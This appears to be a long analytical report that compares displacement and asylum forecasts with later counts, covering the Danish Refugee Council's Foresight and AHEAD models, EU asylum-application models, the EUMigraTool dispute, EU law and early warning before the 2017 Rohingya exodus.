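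Sudan accounts for all of this rise. In March 2023 the council forecast that 4.78 million Sudanese would be displaced at the end of the year. War broke out the next month, and UNHCR's year-end count was 10.8 million. If the council's 101 million includes roughly that number, displacement from the other 25 countries hardly changed, although the model had forecast an increase of nearly 2 million. Without the new war, the 2023 forecast would therefore have been too high rather than too low.

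In 2024 the number of displaced people worldwide rose by 2.2 million more than the council had forecast that March. The council had named Sudan, Myanmar and Burkina Faso as the main sources of growth, but not the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where UNHCR recorded a rise from 6.2 million to 7.8 million internally displaced people as fighting escalated in the east.

#### Six African countries

The table compares the country forecasts in the 2023 edition's annex with the mid-2024 counts in the Africa Center's *Conflicts Causing Record Level of Forced Displacement in Africa* (2024). It covers the six African countries with the most displaced people, whose numbers are in millions. The last two columns give the error of the forecast for the end of 2024 and the error from repeating the 2022 figure.

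| Country | 2022 | Forecast for 2024 | Count in mid-2024 | Foresight's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 4.70 | 4.78 | 12.66 | 62% | 63% |
| DR Congo | 6.60 | 7.07 | 8.02 | 12% | 18% |
| Somalia | 4.72 | 4.94 | 5.02 | 2% | 6% |
| Nigeria | 3.65 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3% | 5% |
| Ethiopia | 5.04 | 5.41 | 3.54 | 53% | 42% |
| South Sudan | 4.53 | 4.75 | 3.37 | 41% | 34% |

Foresight's average error is 29 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for a forecast of no change. The counts are from six months before the forecast date, but using the midpoint between the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 gives almost the same result. Foresight did better in four of the six countries, though only barely in Sudan, and worse in the two where the number fell.

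Part of the error for Ethiopia came from outdated input data. The latest count of internally displaced Ethiopians was from June 2022, five months before the truce in the Tigray war, so the forecast started from a wartime figure. In South Sudan, the number of internally displaced people halved from 2.2 million to 1.1 million, which may reflect a change in counting as well as people returning home.

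### Why the total fell in 2025

In March 2025 the council forecast that displacement would grow by 4.2 million that year and by 6.7 million over two years. According to DevelopmentAid, it expected Sudan and Myanmar to account for nearly half of the growth, with further surges in Afghanistan, DR Congo, Syria, Yemen and Venezuela. A year later, the council listed the five countries where displacement had fallen most in 2025, and four of them were among these seven, according to Myanmar Now's *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million worldwide by 2027*. The table shows approximate changes, based mainly on UNHCR's *Forced displacement crises*.

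| People displaced from | Change in 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | −2.5 million | Returns after the fall of Assad |
| Afghanistan (those abroad only) | −2.2 million | Iran and Pakistan made Afghans leave |
| DR Congo | at least −2.1 million | Returns, many forced when camps around Goma closed |
| Sudan | −1.5 million | Returns to Khartoum and Al Jazirah |

Together these four account for a fall of at least 8.3 million. Since the world total fell by only 5.4 million, displacement from other countries must have risen by about 3 million. The council was right that many crises would get worse, but its forecast was wrong because it did not foresee returns on anything like this scale. Worldwide, 14.7 million displaced people went home in 2025, according to allAfrica's *With 7 in 10 Refugees Living in Long-Term Displacement* (2026).

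Some of these returns were already likely when the forecast came out. Assad had fallen three months earlier, and UNHCR had estimated that millions of Syrians could go home that year. But Foresight uses data only up to the end of the previous year, and its yearly indicators of government and the economy would have mostly reflected conditions under Assad. An analyst reading the news in March 2025 would have had good reason to set aside the model's forecast.

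The Afghan returns were harder for the model to forecast, because its inputs describe only the country people have fled from. Pakistan announced on 7 March 2025 that it was resuming its deportation plan. Iran let the papers of more than 2 million Afghans expire on 20 March and told most of them to leave by July. Indicators of policy in the main host countries might have improved the forecast, but better data on Afghanistan would not have, because these decisions had little to do with conditions there.

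Most of the fall had probably happened by mid-year. UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends report 2025* (2025) counted 5.7 million fewer internally displaced people across 38 countries than six months earlier.

In Sudan, the starting figure matters again. The council forecast that the number of displaced people would grow by 2.1 million from 12.6 million by the end of 2026. IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2025) put the number displaced inside Sudan at 11.6 million at the end of 2024, and about 2.8 million more were abroad, which makes over 14 million. By the end of 2025 the total was 12.9 million, slightly above the council's starting figure but about 1.5 million below the official 2024 total. The council's figure may leave out people who had fled before the war began in 2023, whom UNHCR includes.

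#### What the forecasts measure

The council's publicity has misdescribed its forecasts. Its 2025 press statement said that wars would drive 6.7 million people from their homes in two years, but the model forecasts the net change in the number of displaced people, after subtracting everyone who goes home. The figure was far too high as a forecast of that change, and it would have been far too low as a count of people newly displaced, since 5.4 million people fled abroad in 2025 alone and a much larger number fled within their own countries.

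Aid agencies also don't necessarily have less to do when the number of displaced people falls. In *117.8 million people displaced* (2026), Jan Egeland, who heads the Norwegian Refugee Council, attributed the drop largely to involuntary returns. Nearly 2.9 million Afghans returned in 2025 to a country where services were already overstretched, and most of them told UNHCR that they had little or no choice. A planner who based Afghanistan's aid budget on a perfect forecast of the number of displaced people would have cut it just as those people arrived.

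The Danish Refugee Council released the 2026 edition in April 2026, after war had broken out between Iran, the US and Israel and spread to Lebanon. The forecasts use data from before the end of 2025, and neither Iran nor Lebanon is among the 26 countries covered. The council acknowledged that the 4.2 million did not include people displaced by that war.

### AHEAD's district forecasts

Aid agencies cannot tell from national totals which towns need supplies. The council began work on AHEAD in 2020 to forecast displacement by region and district, first in the borderlands of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. AHEAD also forecasts the total number of people displaced at a given time, rather than new displacements, but it counts only those displaced within their own country.

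Local counts of displaced people come out at irregular intervals, with gaps of several months in some districts. AHEAD is therefore a state-space model, which treats the true number of displaced people in each district as an unknown that changes every month and the counts as occasional measurements of it. It estimates the numbers for missing months along with its other unknowns. In the model, the number of displaced people depends on conditions in the district and its neighbours, including fighting, food shortages, the health of vegetation and the share of people who are underweight.

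Kjærum and Madsen assume that each condition has the same effect in every district and every month. This lets them fit the model to data from all the districts at once, which is necessary because each district has so little data. But the model therefore cannot account for an attack displacing far more people in one district than in another.

Many districts also report exactly the same count month after month, probably because someone copied the old figure without counting again. AHEAD allows for this with a hurdle model, which first estimates whether the figure will change and then by how much. The Munich team uses a similar two-step method for conflict deaths.

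#### The test in Burkina Faso

Kjærum and Madsen made hindcasts four months ahead for 45 provinces at seven dates, 315 in all. AHEAD's average error was 15 per cent. Two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that continued the province's average trend over the past 24 months, each had an average error of 21 per cent.

This is a better test than any the council has published for Foresight, and AHEAD's error was more than a quarter smaller than that of either rule. Copied figures also make a forecast of no change look more accurate than it is, which makes that rule harder to beat. But the 315 forecasts amount to fewer than 315 independent tests, because the 45 provinces were in the same war at each of the seven dates.

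The errors grew when displacement jumped. The average error was 21 per cent in the quarter of cases with the largest changes in numbers (more than 4,759 people in three months) and 34 per cent in the quarter with the largest percentage changes (above 35.4 per cent). Kjærum and Madsen do not give the simple rules' errors for these cases. But a forecast of no change is 26 per cent too low when a number rises by 35.4 per cent, so the no-change rule must have been wrong by at least that much in each of the latter cases. AHEAD's 34 per cent average error may therefore be only a small improvement, or none, in the provinces where a warning would matter most.

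Kjærum and Madsen report that the model has difficulty predicting the start of a displacement crisis or an unprecedented escalation, and they suggest training a separate model only on past surges.

#### Choosing a trigger

To act on a forecast, an agency needs a trigger, which is a forecast level that sets off a plan agreed in advance. Kjærum and Madsen tested two triggers, one of them set at 1,200 more displaced people. With that trigger, the model led to the right decision on whether to act 69 per cent of the time. In 17 per cent of cases, the agency would have done nothing although people fled. In 14 per cent, it would have acted although displacement rose by fewer than 1,200 people. Across the 45 provinces, that makes about eight missed crises and six false alarms each time the council runs the model.

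With a trigger of 10,000, the agency would have acted in only 12 per cent of cases, and 90 per cent of its decisions would have been right. This higher accuracy does not show whether the trigger works, because crises this large are rare and doing nothing is usually right. Out of 100 forecasts, the agency would have acted 12 times and made 10 mistakes. If all 10 were false alarms, only 2 of the 12 warnings were right. If all 10 were missed crises, every warning was right. If the mistakes were evenly split, 7 of the 12 warnings were right, and an agency that never acted would have been right 88 times out of 100, almost as often as one that used the model.

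#### Asking people whether they feel safe

The council pairs its forecasts with interviews, partly because models like AHEAD have trouble predicting major crises. In the Sahel, aid agencies regularly ask residents about safety through a joint scheme called Project 21, which held almost 15,000 interviews in 2022. Kjærum and Madsen grouped these interviews into 246 cases, each covering one district over four weeks, and compared the answers with the violence that followed. Fear of moving around on the edge of town was an especially good warning sign. People who fetch water or firewood there notice armed men before anyone records an attack.

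They tested a trigger based on the share of people who felt they could move around freely. When it was 40 per cent or less, they predicted that violence in the next month would be in the highest quarter of cases. This was right 81 per cent of the time, but a forecaster who never predicted severe violence would be right about 75 per cent of the time, because about three-quarters of cases are outside the highest quarter. The interviews seem to contain a real but modest signal, and there was too little overlap in the data to test whether they also predict displacement.

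### Releasing aid on a forecast

In Akobo, a town in South Sudan on the Ethiopian border, the council has turned forecasts and local knowledge into a plan with steps. Most flight there comes from fighting between the Lou Nuer and the Murle, which tends to start with cattle raids and abductions and grow through revenge. In December 2022, four days of clashes killed 56 people. Kjærum and Madsen describe how the council agreed the steps with local peace committees:

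- If AHEAD forecasts at least 1,000 more displaced people, the council mobilises staff, assesses needs and lists the households that would need help.
- If families on the outskirts also start moving into town or feel unsafe, the peace committees of the communities open talks.
- If raids and killings increase and young men disappear from the markets to join the fighting, the council warns the communities at risk, tells other agencies and moves relief supplies into place.

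The model's forecast alone triggers only low-cost steps that do some good even if nobody flees, which is sensible because the forecasts are often wrong. Warning people is riskier, because a false alarm can lead families to flee or sell their animals needlessly. An armed group that learned of a forecast might also attack first.

The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) says a pilot run by the council in Burkina Faso cut the average response time from 80 days to 40. This does not show how accurate the forecasts were, and part of the gain could come from having staff, lists and plans ready, which an agency could arrange without a model. A count of false alerts would help show what the forecasts contributed. WFP now uses AHEAD's three-month forecasts in its planning and has been testing the approach in DR Congo, Ethiopia and Sudan.

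Schemes like these are rare. Kjærum and Madsen cite a survey of anticipatory action in 2023 that found 47 active schemes worldwide, only one of them for people on the move. Nearly all the others were for hazards such as floods, drought and storms. A year earlier, anticipatory schemes had committed a total of 138 million dollars and reached 3.6 million people.

Part of the difference is that forecasters can see a cyclone days before it lands, and nobody disputes that it is coming. A forecast that people will flee a district implies that their government will fail to protect them. Officials may resent that, and they may be a party to the war. Aid agencies need all sides to let them in, so they have good reason to be careful with such a forecast even when they believe it. The evidence for the benefits of early aid also comes mostly from weather disasters. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization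 estimates that each dollar spent in advance on farming families saves or earns them more than seven, but nobody has shown a similar return for people fleeing a war.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

The US cancelled 83 per cent of the contracts of its aid agency, USAID, in early 2025, and Britain and Germany also cut their aid. The council estimated that aid would reach 57 million fewer people if all US funding ended. By March 2025 aid organisations in Sudan had received less than 5 per cent of the funds they needed for the year, according to Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* (2025). They could not pay to help the people already displaced, let alone the 2.1 million more the council forecast would be displaced.

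The council also argues that underfunding leads to more displacement. In the 2023 edition it reported that where donors had paid for less than two-thirds of a response plan, displacement grew by an average of 46 per cent the following year, compared with 10 per cent where they had paid more. But rapid growth in displacement could instead cause the funding shortfall, because the needs in a quickly worsening crisis will outgrow its budget.

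The 2026 edition similarly reports that funding for peace efforts had fallen by 23 per cent on average in the five countries where displacement grew most in 2025, and had risen by 15 per cent in the five where it shrank most. This is weak evidence that peace funding reduces displacement, because the second group includes Syria, Afghanistan and DR Congo. Displacement fell in Syria after a rebel victory, in Afghanistan after mass expulsions and in DR Congo after camps were closed, and peace funding had little to do with any of these events.

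Less aid has probably lowered the count of displaced people in at least one case. About 651,500 Sudanese refugees went home in 2025, and UNHCR reports that many left because of poor conditions in their host countries, including strained services and shrinking support from donors. Each return would lower Foresight's count by one, unless the person was displaced again inside Sudan.

The council has continued its own forecasting despite the cuts. The Danish and Dutch foreign ministries supported the 2026 edition, and in February 2026 the council published *Anticipating Displacement in Conflict Settings*, a study of how feasible early action would be in seven countries. A project to extend AHEAD runs until December 2027. It aims for more accurate forecasts, national schemes that involve local groups, and more support from policymakers, according to Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian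 Action for Displacement (AHEAD)*.

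## Forecasting asylum applications in Europe

The Danish Refugee Council planned to forecast where displaced people would go, but dropped the idea because populists could use the numbers to stir up fear, according to *Predicting Irregular Migration* (Angenendt, Koch and Tjaden, 2023), a study for the Berlin think tank SWP. European governments want these forecasts because they have to house asylum applicants and decide each claim.

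### The surprise of 2015

The EU received more than 1.2 million asylum applications in 2015, nearly 130 per cent more than the year before, according to *Forecasting Bilateral Refugee Flows with High-dimensional Data and Machine Learning Techniques*, a working paper by Boss, Groeger and colleagues (2023). Until then, most Syrian refugees had stayed in neighbouring countries. Syrians lodged about 720,000 applications in Germany between 2008 and 2020, nearly three times as many as Afghans, the next largest group.

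In February 2015 Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) forecast about 300,000 asylum applications for the year. It raised the figure to 450,000 in May, and in August the interior minister announced a forecast of 800,000 asylum seekers. About 890,000 asylum seekers arrived that year.

The May forecast was half the number of people who arrived in 2015, but only 6 per cent below the number of applications, because the overwhelmed offices registered just 477,000 that year. Many of those who arrived could not apply until 2016, when applications reached 745,000. A model trained on applications therefore reflects both how many people arrive and how fast officials can register them.

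Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK also made forecasts, and had done so systematically since the early 2010s. The EU's asylum agency had run an Early Warning and Preparedness System since 2012. The system collects data from governments on applications and other stages of the asylum process, so most people appear in its data only after they arrive.

Angenendt and colleagues argue that there were plenty of signs in 2015 that more people would move on from Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey, and that politicians paid too little attention. Barker and Bijak call the inflow "relatively unforeseen", but their model in *Could we have seen it coming?* suggests that warning signs of such a crisis could appear in public economic, geopolitical and demographic data. Both judgements were made in hindsight. BAMF's revision in May suggests that officials noticed the rise but badly underestimated it, an error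 that more attention alone might not have corrected.

Several institutions began developing forecasting tools after 2015. The table shows the status of the main ones when Angenendt and colleagues interviewed officials in 2022 and early 2023.

| Institution | What it wanted to forecast | Horizon | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU asylum agency | Applications by nationality and country | 4 weeks | Forecasts not shared outside the agency |
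| Frontex, the EU border agency | Movements along each route | About 3 months | In development |
| European Commission | Irregular migration into and within the EU | 1 week to 3 months | Feasibility study finished, pilot on one route planned |
| BAMF | Migration from countries of origin and transit | 6 months, perhaps 12 | In development |

### The EU asylum agency's model

The most developed of these tools comes from scientists at the EU Agency for Asylum (EUAA) and the European Commission. In *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale*, Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin (2022) forecast weekly asylum applications up to four weeks ahead. The EUAA said the aim was to prepare countries for sudden increases, so that they could process claims quickly and fairly and offer proper reception.

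The system uses a separate model for each pair of origin and destination, such as Syrians applying in Germany, because what drives one flow may have no bearing on another. It covers about 200 countries of origin and 30 of destination. Each model can use past applications and four other kinds of data:

- News events in the country of origin come from GDELT, an automated database of the world's media. The researchers picked 240 of its 316 types of event and gave each a weight, positive if it is likely to make people leave and negative if it is likely to keep them at home.
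- Google Trends provides the relative frequency of searches on 17 topics, including passports, the right of asylum, and the names of transit and destination countries.
- Frontex publishes monthly counts of people detected crossing the EU's external border illegally, by nationality and route.
- Recognition rates give the share of asylum decisions in each European country that grant protection to people of that nationality.

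The list leaves out drought and heat, which is reasonable. In *Climatic conditions are weak predictors of asylum migration*, Schutte, Vestby and colleagues (2021) compared climate with economic and political factors and found that climate was a weak predictor of asylum applications in the EU.

#### How it produces a forecast

The system first checks each series for unusual changes by dividing its average over the last six weeks by its average over the last 24. If the ratio is above 1.1, an analyst gets an alert. For example, if searches for "passport" averaged 66 over six weeks and 55 over 24, the ratio would be 1.2, which is high enough for an alert. The system also estimates how far changes in each series precede changes in applications. If searches for Germany tended to rise ten weeks before applications did, the model could use the search figure from ten weeks ago.

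The second step is an elastic net, a form of regression that chooses the weights β to minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ × [α × Σ|β| + (1 − α) × Σβ²]

Here y is the actual number of applications in a week and ŷ is the model's estimate. The first term measures the model's error on past data, and the rest penalizes large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The |β| part reduces the weights of uninformative inputs to exactly zero, and the β² part spreads the weight among inputs that rise and fall together.

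The penalty is essential because the model trains on only the past year of data, about 52 weeks, and may have hundreds of inputs. Without the penalty, the model could fit that year perfectly and still forecast badly. The researchers refit the model every week, so old patterns drop out after a year.

Forecasts four weeks ahead also need data that do not exist yet, such as next week's searches. The system estimates these data with another statistical model, and errors in these estimates carry over into the final forecast.

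#### The test on 2017 to 2019

Carammia and colleagues made weekly hindcasts from April 2017 to September 2019 and compared them with hindcasts from ARIMA, a standard statistical model, which in this case used only past asylum application numbers.

| Flow | Measure | Their model | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrians in Germany | Average error | 7% | 15.2% |
| Syrians in Germany | Median error | 4% | 14.7% |
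| Afghans in all countries, four weeks after 30 December 2018 | Error in the total | 0.6% | 17.5% |

The Afghan result is a single forecast, chosen as an illustration, that was off by 21 applications out of 3,424. It was hard to predict because applications drop when offices close over Christmas and rebound in January. The researchers report that their model also beat ARIMA for nearly all of the 70 flows they examined in detail.

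The test was easier because it began a year after the EU and Turkey agreed in March 2016 to stop irregular crossings. Boss and colleagues point out that many flows fluctuated around a stable average in this period. The largest errors in the forecasts for Syrians in Germany came at the start, when the training data still included the sharp fall after the deal. The model usually adapted to such changes after a short delay, but Carammia and colleagues did not test it on the 2015 rise in applications.

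They also note that the forecasts for Syrians in Germany stayed within a band of two standard errors in almost every week. But they drew this band around the moving average of the actual applications, so a forecast equal to that average would always have fallen within it.

The model also forecasts only four weeks ahead. Many people who will apply in that time are already in or near Europe, so the forecast can help an asylum office schedule interviews but gives it little time to build housing. A sudden influx would show up late in the registration data and appear too small, because officials can register only a limited number of people each week.

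Carammia and colleagues use the model to explain flows as well as to forecast them. In the first part of the test, the best predictors of Syrian applications in Germany included recognition rates in Greece and searches about Egypt. From the summer of 2018, the best predictors included searches for Greece, Germany and Lebanon, and events in Turkey. The researchers take this as a sign that the migration system had changed. That is possible, but with so many overlapping inputs and only 52 weeks of data, an elastic net can also replace one input with another by chance.

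#### What became of it

In November 2022 EUAA staff told Angenendt and colleagues that the model was "work in progress" and that its forecasts were too unreliable to share with the Commission or national governments. The agency used the model only to report how the importance of different causes of migration changed over time. In 2026 a page on the EUAA website still described the agency as "building" a migration model and testing its potential for forecasting.

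EUROPEUM, a Prague think tank, wrote in 2026 that the early-warning system of the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) uses machine learning to forecast applications and helps governments prepare. The agency's own descriptions are more cautious. The section on situational awareness in its *2025 Consolidated Annual Activity Report of the European Union Agency for Asylum* (2026) covers data exchange between governments and surveys showing that users are satisfied, but no forecasting model. Because the agency does not publish its forecasts, outsiders cannot check how accurate they have been since 2019.

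The changes in 2025 would have been hard to forecast. Applications fell by 19 per cent to about 822,000, mainly because 72 per cent fewer Syrians applied after the fall of Assad. Applications by Afghans already in Europe rose after the EU's top court ruled that Afghan women faced a heightened risk of persecution as a group. News from Afghanistan and border counts would not have helped predict that increase, because these applicants had crossed the border long before.

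The EUAA still issues warnings in words. In a report written before the 2026 war with Iran, it warned that even partial destabilisation of the country, which has 90 million people, could cause refugee movements of "an unprecedented magnitude", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU asylum applications down but Iran concerns mount*. War broke out on 28 February, but the EUAA counted only about 332,000 applications in the first half of 2026, 17 per cent fewer than a year earlier. This does not prove the warning wrong, since it depended on Iran becoming unstable and people can take months to reach Europe, but nobody can score the warning because it gave no probability or date.

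### Forecasts three to twelve months ahead

Boss, Groeger and colleagues (2024) forecast monthly asylum applications by people from 157 countries in each of the 27 EU countries. In *Forecasting bilateral asylum seeker flows with high-dimensional data and machine learning techniques*, they report that their model beats a random walk, the naive forecast that repeats the last known month's figure, at horizons of three to twelve months.

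The 2023 working paper covered 150 countries of origin. The researchers chose 192 search expressions about migration and the economy, translated them into the main languages of those countries, and combined each with the name of every EU country, which gave 5,184 terms such as "visa Germany". Carammia and colleagues instead used Google's ready-made topics, which cannot link a visa search to a particular destination.

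Boss and colleagues added hundreds of data series on the economy, farming, conflict, politics and disasters. They trained several kinds of model on a moving window of 50 months and tested them on flows up to April 2021, including those of 2015 and 2016. The average of a random forest and a gradient-boosting model performed best.

They measured success with the Theil ratio, which divides the model's typical error by the random walk's, much like EconAI's relative error.

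One month ahead, the random walk clearly outperformed the model for all but the smaller flows. For the 20 largest flows, which brought 2.7 million applications between 2008 and 2020, the model did better only from six months ahead. The claimed advantage from three months on therefore depends on which flows the researchers count. It was greatest when they included up to 1,000 flows, most of them small and fairly steady, for which errors would cause governments the least trouble.

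Some of the gain at long horizons may come from the choice of benchmark, a random walk. Boss and colleagues did not report a comparison with an average of past months, which did about as well as machine learning on UNHCR's data for Somalia. One month ahead, however, the random walk has an unfair advantage, because official figures come out late and a forecaster might not yet have the latest month's figure.

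#### What the search data added

Search data made little difference when the model already had the economic and conflict data. On their own, they were usually the worst of the four sets of inputs, except for the 20 largest flows. For those flows, a model that used only searches beat the random walk at six and twelve months, and at twelve months it was slightly better than the models with all the other data.

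Search data are useful for forecasting because Google publishes them within a day, while economic statistics can take months to appear. One likely reason they work only for large flows is that Google reports zero when too few people search for a term. Few people in a small country may search for "embassy Austria" in any month, even if some residents are about to leave.

#### Where the models failed

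Boss and colleagues also tested an elastic net, the method behind the EU agency's model. When they ran it automatically on thousands of flows, some of its errors were "nearly infinitely large", although it worked well for certain steady flows. They did not use the agency's early-warning step to select inputs, so this is not a direct test of that system, but it does show that someone has to check such forecasts before a ministry relies on them.

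Every model that Boss and colleagues plotted missed the collapse in applications when borders closed in early 2020. For Venezuelans in Spain, the model kept forecasting far too many applications afterwards. The researchers say such shocks are impossible to anticipate.

Large rises are also a problem for their best method. A random forest's forecast is an average of outcomes in its training data, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If a flow had never exceeded 5,000 people a month, the forest could not forecast 20,000, whatever the news and search data showed. The researchers show that the ensemble followed the rise in Pakistani applications in Italy in 2015 and 2016 fairly well. But they chose that example from flows where a model had beaten the random walk, and their averages over the whole period do not show how well the ensemble did in 2015 alone.

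### The case against the new tools

Angenendt and colleagues interviewed 26 people in ministries, EU institutions, research projects and aid groups, and concluded that forecasts of arrivals in Europe have little practical value. They consider precise forecasts several months ahead implausible because sudden events such as wars cause many of the large movements. They also found that ministries lack the staff and procedures to use forecasts, and that ministers want a clear answer, while a forecast that reflects the uncertainty gives a wide range.

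Boss and colleagues' model improved on the naive forecast at six and twelve months, so "implausible" is too strong for ordinary years. But governments began paying for forecasts because of crises like that of 2015, and on those the critics have the better case. The agency's model was never tested on that year, and the later study gives no separate score for it.

#### Why governments keep paying

Angenendt and colleagues found several reasons why forecasting tools are built even if they are of little use. Paying for forecasts lets a government look as if it is in control. Ministers can also use the numbers to justify decisions they have already made. Ministries and EU agencies compete for influence, so each gains from having figures that the others lack. Angenendt and colleagues write that Frontex uses its information on irregular migration to win support for its own expansion.

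Aid groups have a similar interest. The Danish Refugee Council and Save the Children both name fundraising as one reason for their models, which gives them a motive to forecast high. The council's record does not show this bias, as most of its past forecasts were too low. The motive alone does not make a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to ask for published accuracy scores.

#### Better data or better models

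Angenendt and colleagues recommend spending on better data before building more tools, and funding forecasts for emergency aid outside Europe first. The advice on data is sound for many countries of origin, where nobody counts departures, but it matters less for forecasting applications in Europe. In 2019, the weekly figures that governments sent to the EU agency were only 6 per cent below the official total, so data quality was probably not the model's main limitation.

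They also overrate forecasts outside Europe. They cite UNHCR's Project Jetson as one example of a tool in practical use, but its models were barely more accurate than an average of past arrivals, and UNHCR has since stopped using it. Their advice to strengthen general crisis warning has a similar problem, because conflict models perform worst on new wars, which are the ones that catch reception offices unprepared.

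### Forecasts for reception, forecasts for deterrence

The sharpest dispute over such tools concerns EUMigraTool, which was meant to help local authorities and aid groups prepare for asylum seekers. ITFLOWS, a research consortium that the EU funded from September 2020 to August 2023, built the tool and also paid for part of the work of Boss and colleagues. One part of the tool forecasts how many asylum seekers will arrive, using Flee, a Brunel University program that simulates individual people moving from conflict zones to safer places. The other part uses machine learning on sources such as Twitter posts to detect social tension over migration in EU countries.

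In September 2022 civil society groups and individuals called in an open letter for the tool's immediate withdrawal. They argued that it could help authorities violate human rights, for example through push-backs, in which guards force people back over a border without letting them ask for asylum. A forecast that 5,000 people will reach a stretch of border next month can lead a town to prepare beds, or a ministry to send more guards or pay a neighbouring country to stop people on the way. Angenendt and colleagues write that European governments usually use extra border capacity for deterrence.

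They describe further risks, including the closure of crossings to asylum seekers and racism against particular nationalities, but cite no case in which a forecast led to a push-back. The lack of cases offers little reassurance, because the tools for Europe were not yet in use.

#### Do limits on data and access help?

Developers can reply that their models do not use personal data, since Google Trends gives only the relative frequency of searches in a whole country and the asylum figures are counts by nationality. This answers much of the privacy concern but not the main objection, because a government can close a crossing to all Afghans without knowing any of their names. Angenendt and colleagues point out that EU law protects personal data much better than data about groups.

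The consortium replied that EUMigraTool had a clearly defined purpose and rejected wider use, although both the Commission and Frontex had shown interest. Rules on access are a better answer than limits on data, but they depend on the people who enforce them. The consortium needed new funding, which put it under pressure to share the tool with EU agencies, and no independent body had the power to supervise it. Restricting access to one tool also doesn't stop others from building their own. Carammia and colleagues published their method in detail, and Frontex has its own data and was building its own model.

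The type of forecast a model produces may matter more than who has access to it. Reception offices need to know how many people will apply for asylum in their country, while border guards need to know where and when people will cross. A model that forecasts only national totals is therefore less useful for stopping people, though a government could still refuse visas to a nationality expected to file many applications.

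The EU agency and BAMF have both withheld data because others might exploit it politically. This secrecy reduces the risk of misuse, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how good the forecasts are. By contrast, anyone can check the monthly forecasts from VIEWS. Publishing old forecasts after the period they cover would allow such checks and give little help to border guards.

### What EU law does with forecasts

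The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets strict duties, such as testing, documentation and human oversight, for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In migration, Annex III lists lie detectors and systems that assess the risk a person poses, help officials examine applications, or identify people, all of which concern individuals. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to include forecasts of how many people will come, but the final text left them out, so a ministry can use such a forecast without meeting the high-risk duties.

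The EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, which has applied since 12 June 2026, gives forecasts a more official role. Its yearly cycle began in November 2025 with the Commission's first annual report on asylum and migration, which is meant to serve as an early-warning tool and draws on data from the EU's asylum agency. The report's projections pointed to a further fall in illegal arrivals in 2026, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission launches first Annual Migration Management Cycle*. Detections had already fallen by 35 per cent in the year the report covers, so extending that trend would also have given a fall.

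The European Commission uses the report to decide which countries are under migratory pressure, at risk of it or facing a significant migratory situation. It then proposes how much help the other members should give. The Pact sets a minimum of 30,000 relocations a year or 600 million euros, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches first annual migration management cycle*. The contributions are legally binding once the Council has agreed them.

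The Commission classed 12 countries, including Germany, France and Belgium, as at risk of migration pressure. Belga's *EU lists Belgium as at risk for migration pressure* reports that the factors included numbers of migrants and asylum applications, GDP and population. Most of these describe the present or the past, so the category is closer to a ranking of current burdens than to a forecast. If the Commission relied more on forecasts, governments would have money at stake in the results and a reason to dispute any model that showed them at low risk.

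The rules may also make applications harder to forecast, because policy affects where people apply. *The externalities of immigration policies on migration flows* (2024) estimates that when a country puts an origin on its list of safe countries, applications from there fall by 29 per cent and some people apply elsewhere instead. In December 2025 the EU agreed on a common approach to such lists. Mazzantini (2026), in *Migrants*, attributes the fall in applications in 2025 mainly to tighter controls on the routes and deals with other countries, not to safer conditions at home. The EUAA puts more weight on a mix of causes, but on either view a model without policy data would have missed part of the fall.

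The asylum agency is redesigning its early-warning data to fit the Pact and warns that some figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Its model is trained on the previous 12 months of data, which until mid-2027 would include applications made under the old rules.

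## Myanmar 2017, Ukraine 2022 and Sudan 2023: sudden flight and what was known beforehand

In 2015, European asylum offices had months between the first signs of a rise in arrivals and the peak, but neighbouring countries had only days when people fled Myanmar in 2017, Ukraine in 2022 and Sudan in 2023. All three countries already had armed conflict and displaced people, so a forecast of more conflict and displacement would have been correct but of little use. Agencies needed to know when a much larger exodus would start, how many people would come and where they would go.

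### Myanmar: a top-ranked risk and a "standing start"

On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked a military outpost in Myanmar's Rakhine State. The army responded by burning Rohingya villages across the north of the state, and the inhabitants fled to Bangladesh. *Independent evaluation of UNHCR's emergency response to the Rohingya refugees influx* (Sida, Jahan and colleagues, 2018) gives estimates of how many had arrived.

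| Date | Arrivals since 25 August |
|---|---|
| 27 August 2017 | 5,200 |
| 5 September | 123,000 |
| 8 September | 270,000 |
| 12 September | 370,000 |
| End of October | 609,000 |
| End of February 2018 | 671,000 |

The count rose by about 49,000 a day between 5 and 8 September, though part of that increase may come from staff counting people who had crossed earlier.

#### What the indicators showed

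The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, forecasts mass killing rather than displacement. Each year it ranks countries by the risk that a government will start a new campaign that kills at least 1,000 civilians within a year. The score is the average of three models. One uses political features such as authoritarian rule, discrimination and earlier mass killings. Another uses forecasts of coups and civil wars, on the theory that threatened rulers turn to violence. The third is a random forest that draws on many predictors.

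The Early Warning Project's *2015 statistical risk assessment* (2015) ranked Myanmar's risk highest in the world for the second year running. In April 2017, four months before the exodus, Myanmar ranked third, behind Sudan and Yemen, according to The Independent's *Global risk of genocide hits 10-year high*. Those scores used data only up to 2015, but the analysts' commentary in the project's *Countries Most Likely to Experience State-Led Mass Killing* (2017) added that attacks on the Rohingya in late 2016 could signal a major escalation.

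This is one of the better results for an indicator model in this field, but a top-ranked country still has a fairly low probability of an onset. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum says that fewer than two such campaigns start in an average year, and that even the highest-risk countries have less than a one-in-ten chance of one. If Myanmar's risk was, say, 8 per cent a year, the chance of an onset within three years was about 22 per cent.

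Human forecasters were not alarmed either. In February 2016 the project asked users of a public forecasting site whether a new mass killing would begin in Myanmar that year, and named the Rohingya as possible victims. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a new episode of mass killing in Myanmar* (2016) records 385 participants and a final estimate of 1 per cent, though a low figure was natural by late December, when only days were left. The project found no new mass killing in 2016 and closed the question as "no".

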